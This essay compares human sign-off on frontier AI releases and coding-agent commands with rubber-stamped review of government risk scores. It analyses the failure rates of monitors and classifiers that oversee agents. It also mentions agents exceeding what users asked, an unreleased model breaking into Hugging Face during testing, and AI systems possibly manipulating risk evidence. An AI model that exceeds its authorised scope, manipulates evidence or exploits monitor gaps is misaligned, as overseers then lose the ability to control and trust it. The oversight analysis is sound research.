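# Human sign-off in frontier AI and the lessons of rubber-stamped government review

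## What a human sign-off is and how to judge one

A human sign-off is a person's approval before an automated decision takes effect or an AI system goes into use. The work involved varies widely. A caseworker in a child welfare agency reads a risk score, which is a number or category that an algorithm produces to predict an outcome such as neglect or abuse, and confirms whether the agency should investigate the family. The chief executive of an AI company reads a summary of test results and approves the release of a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time. The caseworker judges one prediction about one family and then moves on to the next case, while the executive judges a whole system, perhaps a few times a year, and the approval covers whatever people later do with it.

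Most of the research concerns the caseworker. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on this kind of review and concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies assume, so the review makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. Whether that holds for frontier AI is an open question, partly because Green limited his claim to the judgment a person makes when an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision. That includes a programmer who approves one command from an AI system, but not an executive who approves a release. The executive's approval is in some ways closer to the remedy Green proposed, which was for agencies to justify in writing why they should use an algorithm at all and then win public approval before using it. AI companies do write such justifications, but each company approves its own.

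### Terms

A checkpoint is a point where a process may not continue until a named person or body approves. The sign-off is that approval. A rubber stamp is a checkpoint whose reviewer approves almost regardless of what is submitted.

Two rates help tell a rubber stamp from a working checkpoint. The approval rate is the share of all submitted items that the reviewer approves, and the catch rate is the share of harmful items that the reviewer refuses. A reviewer who approves 99 items in 100 may have stopped every harmful one or none of them. Anyone with the logs can calculate the approval rate, but to measure the catch rate, somebody has to know independently which items were harmful, either because the harm came out later or because a tester planted known harmful items among the real ones. Model releases are few and experts disagree about which were harmful, so a strict catch rate can hardly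 be measured, and any judgment of the sign-off has to rely more on the reasons behind each decision.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes how it arises in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The machine's suggestion frames the options before the person starts thinking, and people defer most readily on specialised material that they feel unqualified to judge. EDPS argues that if a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even though a person signed it.

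Legitimation means making a decision or system appear justified, whether or not the review improved it. This is not bad in itself, because a review that stops harmful items gives people a good reason to accept the rest. It becomes a problem when people would accept the system just as readily if the reviewer caught nothing.

### Three kinds of sign-off in frontier AI

#### Releasing a model

Companies decide on releases under a safety framework, which is their own published set of rules on the tests and safeguards a model needs before training, internal use or release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first run automated tests for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research, and record the results in a Capabilities Report. If a model crosses a danger threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which describes how the model could lead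 to severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage), which safeguards address each route to harm, how well they work and what risk remains. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the reports and can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions.

The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, then decides. That person sees mainly what employees have written and the internal advisory group's assessment of it, although OpenAI may add outside testers and experts. The advisory group has no veto, and OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and may decide without it. The company's board can reverse the decision. The framework sets no deadline for the decision and has a fast track for risks that develop suddenly.

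Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, requires its main sign-off every three to six months rather than for each new model. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the CEO and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report that covers the evidence on what the models can do, the protections in place, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify it. One approval can therefore cover several models, though the officer also approves individual development and deployment decisions, and Anthropic promises to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, normally learn of the approval afterwards. They must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already impose much of the risk.

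Companies no longer review models only at release. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next. A sign-off at release can come too late, because a model that employees already use widely can do harm before anyone decides whether to sell it.

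#### Approving an agent's single actions

An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands. Many agents send their user a permission prompt, a request to approve one action before it runs. The user, often a programmer with other work to do, is the reviewer. Each prompt shows the proposed command or file change. The user may see dozens of prompts in a working session and usually answers within seconds.

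How often Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks a person for approval depends on its settings. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that with manual approval, the agent asks before it runs commands or modifies files. Users can choose "Yes, don't ask again" for some tools, as Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes, and they can write rules that pre-approve or block specific tools. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default on several subscription plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). On those plans, a person no longer looks at each action unless the user switches back to manual approval.

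OpenAI lists human approval of agent actions among its possible safeguards against a model that pursues harmful aims of its own. It says the system can ask for approval by default, or only when a second AI model, acting as a monitor, flags an action. With a monitor, the reviewer gets fewer harmless requests but never sees a harmful action that the monitor misses.

#### Authorizing military and infrastructure uses

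Human sign-off can mean a commander approving a target that software has proposed, a head of state deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, or an engineer approving a change to a power grid or cloud network. The reviewer in these cases usually holds a formal office or a technical post, and sees a machine's recommendation or warning and whatever supporting data the system displays. These decisions vary widely in how often they arise and how quickly they must be made. A leader warned of incoming missiles would have minutes to decide, and may never face the choice in a term of office. Requests to approve targets can arrive many times a day in wartime. A planned change to a network can wait for a scheduled review, while a fault in the same network may need an immediate response.

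Some organisations ask for more than one signature. OpenAI, for instance, wants several people to review and approve any change to its critical infrastructure. A second reviewer helps only if they review the matter independently, since two people who rely on the same screen can make the same mistake.

Mistakes in military and infrastructure approvals also have different consequences. The user of a coding agent can often restore a deleted file from a backup, and a company can withdraw a hosted model from its customers, but a military strike can't be undone. Refusing approval can be dangerous too, if the threat was real or the grid needed the change.

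### Three claims that people run together

Someone who defends a human sign-off may be making one of three claims. The first is that the reviewer catches errors. The second is that the review does good in other ways, even if the reviewer never refuses anything. A team that must put a report before an executive has to run the tests and write down the results, and may fix a fault before anyone asks about it. Anthropic reasons similarly when it says that publishing its safety goals creates a "forcing function" for work that would otherwise struggle for priority and resources. The third claim is that the review makes the system acceptable to regulators, customers, courts and the people whom the decision affects.

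These claims need different kinds of evidence. A catch rate is evidence about how well sign-off catches errors. Evidence for the other good effects would come from comparing what teams do with and without the checkpoint. Acceptability depends on how outsiders respond, and they may approve of a review that catches nothing, because they can see that somebody signed but seldom what that person would have refused.

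Legal rules can widen this gap. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as Green notes, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Under such wording, adding a person can take a decision out of the restricted class, and only further inquiry would show whether that person contributed anything. The social psychologist Nicolas Spatola, writing about American policy in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), argues similarly that legislators who rely on human review may mistake a person's presence for the exercise of judgment.

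A weak review can leave a system more dangerous than no review. The EDPS warns that organisations may test their systems less thoroughly because they expect the operator to notice the defects. Green thinks agencies and vendors can also shift blame onto low-ranking staff who had little power over the system. That worry applies quite well to permission prompts, since the user who clicked "yes" did approve the command, but less well to a model release, where the person at the top signs off.

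### Five questions for any sign-off

EDPS, drawing on earlier research by Sterz and colleagues, lists four conditions that human oversight must meet to be effective. The reviewer needs a means to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to use the override, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions describe the reviewer's position. Judging a sign-off also requires checking the record of past decisions and what happens to the approval, and five questions cover all of this.

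*What can the reviewer see?* A programmer may read a command in full and still not know what it will do on a distant server. The test results an executive reads are also incomplete, since OpenAI treats any one-time test of a model as a lower bound on what the model may do in use. Anthropic says that once models are highly capable, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and the assessors would have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence.

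*Do time and skill suffice?* That depends on the task as much as on the person. In an example from EDPS, checking that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. Skill can also fade as people use AI. Spatola reports from his own research that people given direct answers by an AI system came to rely on it more and later missed even obvious errors. OpenAI's framework includes a demanding standard for agents, namely studies in which users with the relevant expertise reliably understood a monitor's warnings and acted on them before significant harm occurred.

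*Can the reviewer refuse, and with what consequences?* A reviewer who has to answer for the delay may not feel free to reject, even when the option exists. EDPS observes that operators may let an output stand because they fear the consequences of overriding a machine that later proves right. A programmer who refuses a command loses a minute or two, but refusing a release can lose a company revenue and its lead over a rival, and the executive who decides is also responsible for both. Who appointed the reviewer and whether anyone can overrule a refusal also matter.

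*Has the reviewer ever refused, and were the refusals right?* The test is whether the refused items were the harmful ones. The number of refusals alone doesn't show this, because a reviewer who never refuses may have seen nothing harmful, and one who refuses often may be objecting at random. For model releases, a count of yes and no would also miss partial refusals, such as when a company delays a model, restricts who may use it or adds safeguards.

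*What do people use the approval for afterwards?* Investigators may use it to reconstruct who knew what. It may also cover much more than the reviewer examined. A programmer who chooses "don't ask again" after looking at one action approves many others unseen, and an executive who approves a release also approves uses that nobody tested. A company or government may cite the approval as proof that the system is safe, which is fair only if the reviewer could see the relevant evidence, had the time and skill to weigh it, and was free to say no.

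## Human review of government risk scores

Courts, police forces and welfare agencies use risk scores to help decide whom to detain, which families to investigate and which jobseekers to train. An official usually makes the final decision and may override the score, replacing it with their own judgement. Green's claim that reviewers mostly miss the algorithms' errors rests largely on experiments, while his claim that this review legitimises the algorithms rests on what agencies and courts have said in defence of them.

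### Green's argument

Green's 41 policy documents consist of 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in American courts and child welfare. He grouped them by the role they give the human. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the score.

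He then asks whether people can do these things. A ban on solely automated decisions changes little, because a nominal reviewer satisfies it and a person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes public cases. Many laws with such a ban also let people request human review afterwards, but this helps only those who know about the right, and only after the decision has hurt them.

Giving reviewers discretion works little better, because people make mistakes both when they follow an algorithm and when they depart from it. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often depart from pretrial risk scores, mostly to detain people recommended for release. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A reviewer who often overrides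 an algorithm may therefore be making decisions worse.

The extra requirements for "meaningful" review also have problems. In several experiments, explanations of an algorithm's output led people to trust it more even when it was wrong, and letting people see how a model worked made them worse at spotting its errors. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green attributes much of this to a mismatch in the reviewers' job. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

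Some of Green's evidence is more favorable to human oversight. An evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that child welfare staff overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Other experiments suggest that people do better if they have to commit to a preliminary judgment before they see the algorithm's. Green grants that how effective human oversight can be is an open empirical question, so his claim is best read as describing what usually happens and putting the burden of proof on whoever says a particular review works.

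As evidence of legitimation, Green cites agencies, vendors and courts that appeal to human review when defending algorithms. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its jobseeker algorithm as objective and precise, but told critics it was only a "second opinion" that a person would check. Green doesn't measure how far the public believed these defenses.

He presents legitimation as a consequence of poor error-catching, but he also argues that it would remain a problem even if the reviewers were excellent. A facial recognition system that never misidentified anyone could still extend police surveillance further than a city wants, and good human review would make the system harder to oppose. Catching every error would not resolve an objection to the system's purpose.

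In the written justification that Green wants, an agency would first rule out uses that violate fundamental rights. For the rest, it would assess how much individual judgment the decision needs and use rigorous, transparent tests to assess how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is weak. The agency can rely mainly on the algorithm if it is strong and the decision needs little judgment. In mixed cases, people should decide without the algorithm unless experiments show that it improves their decisions. Developers would run these experiments before adoption, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring overrides afterwards.

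The next step is public approval. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could use notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and must respond to the public's comments.

### Profiling jobseekers in Poland

Poland tried something close to the arrangement Green criticises, and its labour ministry counted the overrides. From 2014 to 2019 the country's job centres sorted unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined what help each person could apply for. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by the sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes the 24-question questionnaire behind the profiles. The software used existing records to answer eight of the questions, on matters such as age, sex and length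 of unemployment. A counsellor asked the other 16 in an interview and matched each reply to a fixed list of answers that the jobseeker couldn't see. Each answer carried points, which the software used to calculate the person's "distance from labour market" and "job readiness" and assign a profile.

Profile I was for people who seemed likely to find work soon. People in profile II could get the widest range of training and subsidies. Those in profile III could use almost none of the regular programmes, and the special programmes meant for them hardly existed. According to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article published by HIIG, a Berlin research institute, 2% of the unemployed were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

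Counsellors could change the result, but they had to type a justification, and a highlighted on-screen warning reminded them that the system recorded every change. In its handbook, the ministry told them they could use the option when a person's attitude seemed not to match the answers given. The ministry therefore meant the override at least partly to stop jobseekers from gaming the questionnaire, rather than to correct the questionnaire's mistakes.

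In a 2015 letter, the ministry reported that counsellors had changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. At that rate, a counsellor with the average caseload of 234 unemployed people would change one or two profiles. Later counts were higher but still below 4%. Counsellors knew they could change a profile, since 49.3% of them had done so at least once.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute the reluctance partly to the justification required for changing the computer's answer, which took time to write and which the ministry could inspect, whereas accepting the answer required no explanation. The researcher Jędrzej Niklas gives similar reasons in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*: staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. The average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 most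 took four minutes or less.

The override rate leaves out some of what the counsellors did. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that many were critical of the algorithm and worked around it without openly correcting it. The interview gave them plenty of room to do this. Homelessness, for instance, was missing from the 22 listed obstacles to finding work, so some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Some also made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. The counsellors' judgment shaped the results before the official review began, and it didn't always help the jobseeker.

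Challenges from outside institutions eventually ended the scheme. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, went to court to obtain the scoring rules. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the profiling ineffective and possibly discriminatory, partly because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in profile III. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. The Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified what data the tool could use. The government then legislated to end profiling by December 2019. This fits Green's preference for institutional review, although the review came years after adoption and the court decided on a procedural ground.

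Reported figures for two Spanish systems are also low. Police use VioGén to estimate the risk that someone who has reported violence by a partner will suffer it again. Catalan prisons use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or turn violent.

| System | What the score informs | Share of results that staff changed |
|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | Access to job programmes | 0.58% (ministry count, 2015) |
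| VioGén, Spain | Police protection | About 5% (reported) |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | Prison leave and parole | About 3% (reported) |

The VioGén figure comes from an outside audit by the Eticas Foundation and the RisCanvi figure from press reports, so both are rougher than the Polish count.

### What a low override rate can show

A low override rate can mean that reviewers approve scores without properly checking them, or that the scores are rarely wrong. If every override corrects a real error, the share of errors caught is the override rate divided by the tool's error rate. If some overrides are themselves mistakes, the share is lower. Reviewers in Poland overrode 0.58% of results. If the tool was wrong in 0.6% of cases, they could have caught nearly every error. If it was wrong in 10% of cases, they caught at most about 6% of the errors, and if it was wrong in 20%, at most about 3%.

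The accurate-score explanation is hard to believe in Poland, where it would require the scores to have been right more than 99 times in 100. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the tool's data were unreliable, and that its designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance rather than to their results. For example, the ministry tuned the formula to put 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others, and later changed the target to 70% and 15%. Only about 2% of people ended up in profile I, far below either target.

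Still, nobody can calculate the real catch rate, because the ministry never estimated people's chances of finding work and so had no way to judge whether a profile was correct. Waiting to see who found a job wouldn't have solved this, because if someone was denied training under profile III and then stayed unemployed, the profile would look correct.

For VioGén and RisCanvi, too, the override rate alone can't show whether human review works. Better evidence would start with an independent measure of how often the score is wrong, or with planted errors. An agency could also have staff record their own judgment before they see the score, which would show whose judgment the score changed and in which direction. The agency would also have to follow up both overridden and accepted scores, since Green's evidence on judges suggests that many overrides are mistakes.

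### Experiments on deference in the Netherlands

Some experimental evidence counts against the simple view that people defer to machines. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction that other evidence contradicted. Some were told that it came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. If people are especially inclined to defer to machines, those who were told it came from an algorithm should follow it more often.

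Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people follow advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a human expert. They found no significant difference in their first study, with 605 citizens, or their second, with 904. The second study also varied the ethnic background of the person the advice was about. Participants followed the advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about that person's group, and the source of the advice made no significant difference to this. They call this selective adherence. It may be a worse fault in a reviewer than uniform deference, because the errors that get through are the ones that harm groups people already distrust.

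The third study repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. Dutch tax authorities had relied on an algorithm that used nationality as a predictor, and officials' decisions had discriminated against minorities. The civil servants again showed no extra deference to the algorithm, and this time they showed no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination and to biased algorithms. That is plausible, but the second and third studies differed in participants as well as timing, so the results can't show that the scandal was the cause. They also don't show how long such alertness lasts.

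These results limit Green's first claim less than they might seem to. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from a machine with advice from a person, so they could have found no automation bias, as they define it, even if people deferred too much to both. Answering a survey also differs from working through a caseload. Disagreeing with the score took the Polish counsellors extra time and exposed them to scrutiny from their superiors, so a person with no psychological bias towards machines might have accepted it just as often.

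### How courts have treated the human step

*State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016, is Green's main example of legitimation. The case concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years. The court worried that the tool might be inaccurate or biased and that relying on it might violate due process. It still allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion and the score did not determine the sentence, and it required a list of known concerns to accompany each score. It upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.

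Green sees a contradiction here. There's no reason to use the score if it may inform only sentences the judge would have reached anyway, since it can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. This is slightly unfair to the court, because a score can change the outcome in some cases without having changed it in this one. But his main point holds. The court relied on the judge's discretion to answer doubts about COMPAS's quality that a validation study should have answered, and it did so without evidence that judges can tell a good score from a bad one. The studies Green cites suggest that people often don't notice how much a score has influenced them, so a judge's sincere statement that it made no difference is weak evidence.

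The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information about its method and argued that the lender made the decision, so the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions didn't apply to its own calculation. The court held that the calculation is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise the person might get no explanation, because the bureau wouldn't have to give one and the lender wouldn't have the information to do so.

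In *Loomis* it was enough that the judge could disagree with the score, whereas the European court considered how strongly the score governed the lender's decision. The European court's approach narrows the loophole Green found in the word "solely". It also gives override rates some legal importance, since a lender that almost never departs from a score is presumably drawing on it strongly. But the court didn't say how strong the reliance must be, and its case involved a score that one company sold to another. An agency that builds its own tool and has its staff approve the results would present a somewhat different case.

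### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many used in welfare, policing, migration and the courts. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

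These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as deciding on benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

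Article 14 requires more than a signature, and it names automation bias, which Green worried about. But awareness of the bias is a modest remedy, given his evidence that it persists after training and even after explicit instructions to verify. The article sets no minimum time per case and no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, likewise argues that both laws neglect the quality of oversight and the overseer's place in the wider system of governance. A Polish counsellor with four minutes per interview could still have accepted nearly all of the system's results, even with an override button and a lesson on automation bias.

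### Conditions behind the public-sector finding

Officials rubber-stamp risk scores in large part because of how agencies organise the work. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that earlier research concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected their circumstances. She groups the influences on frontline oversight under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Four conditions probably caused most of the rubber-stamping in the Polish case.

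Two of the obstacles to careful review were the number of cases and the lack of time. Each counsellor had hundreds of clients, and the fixed questionnaire took up the few minutes available for each. Checking a score properly means gathering information that the score left out, and nobody can do that in fifteen seconds per question. With so many routine cases, even a careful reviewer would have had trouble noticing an unusual one.

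Counsellors also lacked feedback. Jobseekers often didn't know which profile they had, and the scheme gave them no way to appeal it, so counsellors seldom heard about mistakes. Reviewers can't improve with practice if they don't learn which past approvals were wrong. If Alon-Barkat and Busuioc are right about the childcare benefits scandal, it gave Dutch officials feedback, though crudely and very late.

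The last is that disagreeing with a profile took more work than accepting it. Only counsellors who changed a profile had to write a justification and leave a record for the ministry to inspect. Green lists written justifications and supervisor approval for overrides as mechanisms researchers should test, since they might discourage the harmful overrides that judges make. But in Poland the requirement applied to good and bad overrides alike, and counsellors responded by making hardly any.

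## Approving a coding agent's commands: the Claude Code study

A coding agent's permission prompts are easier to test than the Polish profiles, because a researcher can show users a command known to be dangerous and record whether they approve it. Anthropic published such an experiment in August 2026 to support its decision to let software approve most of Claude Code's actions. Participants refused fewer than one in seven of the dangerous commands.

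### What a permission prompt shows

Even in Claude Code's manual mode, commands that only read, such as listing a folder, usually run without a prompt. The example prompt in Anthropic's documentation has a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (npm test) and a question about whether to proceed. The user can approve once, approve and stop further prompts for similar commands, approve and leave later decisions to an automated check, or refuse. If the user refuses, the agent stops unless the user types a comment, in which case it receives the comment as the reason and keeps working.

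If the user chooses to stop further prompts for a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), the program saves a permanent rule for the whole project. A user who approves one test run this way also approves later runs with different settings, even in sessions weeks later.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files, shows that the text of a command can reveal little about what it will do. The line "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it allows whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the reported incidents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the facts needed to judge an action may lie outside it. Deleting a folder, for example, may be unsafe if a colleague still uses it.

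### How users respond

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of prompts, and in August it reported 97%. The two figures may cover different users or kinds of prompt, so the increase may not be real. Anthropic attributes the high rate partly to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them. It also says that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, adds habit and pressure to deliver as possible causes, and cautions against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust.

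Many users avoid at least some of the prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allow every shell command, and another 43% allow programs such as Python that can run almost anything, which has much the same effect. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules, so either 48% or about 24% of users have very broad rules. In addition, 62% of users had either used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

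New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reported on an earlier Anthropic study. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that experienced users in the same usage records also interrupt the agent more often. Some may be watching the agent as it works instead of approving each step, while others may have stopped checking. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports of file damage.

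### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what the testers thought was a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

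The testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to Claude Code's auto mode classifier, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%, and its rate didn't fall in longer sessions.

The fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. They may already have had a habit of clicking through prompts, not understood the command, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. If fatigue did cause the fall, showing fewer prompts would help somewhat, but the catch rate would still be poor even early in a session.

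Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that the testers refused. The other figures in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the classifier therefore raises the catch rate by about 0.6 percentage points, but the user has to answer every prompt to get that gain. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were mostly hard for people to recognise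 too.

Letting a person overrule the classifier could make matters worse. If testers had the final say on the 937 commands it blocked and answered as they did in the experiment, only 137 would stay blocked. This assumption is pessimistic, since a warning from the classifier would probably make people look harder. The risk would not arise if the second reviewer could only block more commands, not approve ones the classifier had blocked.

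### Why an approval rate is not a catch rate

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. The experiment supports that suspicion, but the approval rate alone could not have established it. Suppose, for illustration, that users answer 100,000 prompts and one command in 1,000 is dangerous (the true proportion is unknown). At a refusal rate of 3%, users refuse 3,000 commands, which include about 14 of the 100 dangerous ones if the catch rate is 13.6%. Fewer than 0.5% of their refusals therefore concern a dangerous command.

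The share of refusals that concern a dangerous command is *p* × *c* / *r*, where *p* is the share of commands that are dangerous, *c* is the catch rate and *r* is the refusal rate. Here that is 0.001 × 0.136 / 0.03, or about 0.45%.

If 100 of 100,000 commands were dangerous, a reviewer who refused all 100 and 2,900 harmless ones would have the same 97% approval rate as one who refused 3,000 harmless commands and approved every dangerous one. A low refusal rate is proof of missed harmful items only when those items outnumber the refusals. Harmful items very likely did outnumber refusals among the Polish profiles, where counsellors changed fewer than one in 100, but dangerous commands probably make up much less than 3% of all commands.

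Most refusals probably have little to do with danger. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they step in while an agent is working, and let them give several reasons. The most common reason, which 65% chose, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. 54% stepped in because it had picked a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A user can refuse many commands for good reasons and still be a weak safeguard against the rare destructive one.

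Planted test cases avoid the problem, but they measure a catch rate well only if the planted commands resemble real ones. The tester should also count how many harmless commands the reviewer refuses, since a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every dangerous command. Anthropic gave no such count for the people or the classifier in its experiment, but in March it had reported that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its own employees' work. If that rate and the 89% catch rate both held for the 100,000 commands above, the classifier would block about 89 dangerous commands and 400 harmless ones. Nearly one in five of its blocks would then stop a dangerous command, compared with fewer than one in 200 human refusals. This estimate combines results from two different tests and is a little unfair to people, who may refuse a harmless command because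 they want something else done.

### Weaknesses of the experiment

The experiment supported a new default in a product that Anthropic sells. Auto mode also makes the product more useful, since the agent can work for hours without waiting for anyone, and Anthropic says that business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. An outside vendor recorded the answers, but Anthropic published the results in a product announcement that lacks details needed to judge them. The participants are "professional testers" in the text and "developers" in a chart. The announcement also omits how many different commands the vendor used and whether the vendor chose at random when the dangerous prompt would appear. If it appeared late mostly for people who clicked quickly, some of the decline over a session would reflect differences between participants rather than fatigue.

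The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and a programmer whose database is at stake might read more carefully than someone paid to complete a session on an unfamiliar project. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual, so a real programmer with a deadline might do worse. The 13.6% figure is therefore a rough guide to how people behave at work, even though its sampling error is only about two percentage points either way.

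The choice of command probably made the classifier look better than it is, because a model can recognise a clearly dangerous command from its text, whereas many real accidents depend on what the user meant. Simon Willison, an independent developer who writes about AI tools, accepted that asking people to confirm every few steps doesn't make them safe. But he noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

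### How the automated check makes mistakes

In auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March, the agent can read files, edit files inside the project folder and run commands that the user's narrower rules allow, all without review by the classifier. Very broad rules, such as one allowing any Python command, stop applying. For everything else, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it examines the action again with more reasoning, which removes most false alarms. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. After a block, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval.

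In Anthropic's March test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user asked for. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set left out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

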